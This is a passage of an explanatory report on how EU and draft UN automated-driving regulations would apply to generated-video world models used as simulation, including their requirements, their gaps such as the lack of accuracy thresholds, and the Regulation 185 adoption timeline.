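| Requirement | What it could mean for a video world model |
|---|---|
| Models with random outcomes "shall be characterised in terms of their variance" | Generate each scene many times and report how often a collision appears |
| Engineers must be able to repeat a run exactly | Store the model version, the inputs and the starting noise |
| Search the inputs for "unstable or unrealistic behaviour" | Try hidden pedestrians, slippery roads and paths that end in a crash |
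| Use "sanity/consistency checking procedures whenever data allows" | Count objects before and after they are hidden, and compare the car's motion with the commanded path |
| Compare the simulation with the real world | Film track tests and have the model generate the same events |
| Add "proper safety margins" that depend on the uncertainty | Require a larger distance from pedestrians than the video alone would suggest |

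The regulation also calls for manufacturers to separate uncertainty that they can only estimate from uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce. S-QUBED is designed to make a similar separation for text prompts, but it treats uncertainty from a vague prompt as irreducible. In traffic, much of the irreducible uncertainty is about what other people will do.

Other requirements fit video models less well. Manufacturers have to check the program for logical and numerical errors. This can show that a neural network runs as designed, but not that it learned the right behavior. They must also choose enough test scenarios for the simulation to perform "in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". That requirement is hard for a video model to meet, because such models often fail in situations unlike their training clips.

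The most important gap is that the rules set no numerical threshold for acceptable accuracy. The manufacturer chooses the measures and must justify the difference it tolerates between simulation and reality. The authority then examines the documents and "may carry out physical tests of the complete integrated tool". The rules do not specifically require the manufacturer to measure how often the simulation shows a safe outcome where a crash would happen. A manufacturer could therefore report small average errors in position and speed without anyone knowing that rate.

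The requirements also apply only to simulation used for validation, not to generated clips used to train a driving policy. The finished driving system still has to meet the regulation's safety requirements.

Besides simulation, the regulation lists tests with target objects, including a pedestrian who crosses the lane at 5 kilometres per hour. For vehicles that drive in parking facilities, one test uses a pedestrian who is hidden at first, similar to the parked-van example. After approval, manufacturers must report serious incidents without delay and show each year that performance on the road is consistent with the earlier assessment. These reports could reveal that a simulation was too optimistic, but only after people had been at risk.

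*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026. It added requirements for cars that park themselves, including a test with moving objects hidden from view, but left the requirements for simulation unchanged.

### The UN rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved international rules for driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules were not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, to the participating countries on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027, the regulation will be adopted and will enter into force on the date of its adoption.

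According to one of the chairs of the drafting group, the rules rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's "safety case" and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is free from unreasonable risk. Generated video could become part of that evidence if the manufacturer can defend its use.

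A parallel text, a global technical regulation, serves countries with other approval systems, such as the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, explains that simulation must be credible, that its limitations must be understood, and that authorities may demand audits or further tests. A June 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For a video world model, a complete list of limitations would include the kinds of objects that vanish from its videos and the kinds of crashes it fails to show.

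These descriptions refer to simulation in general. A working group of the same UN forum is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles, which may give more specific guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group plans to submit it in June 2027.
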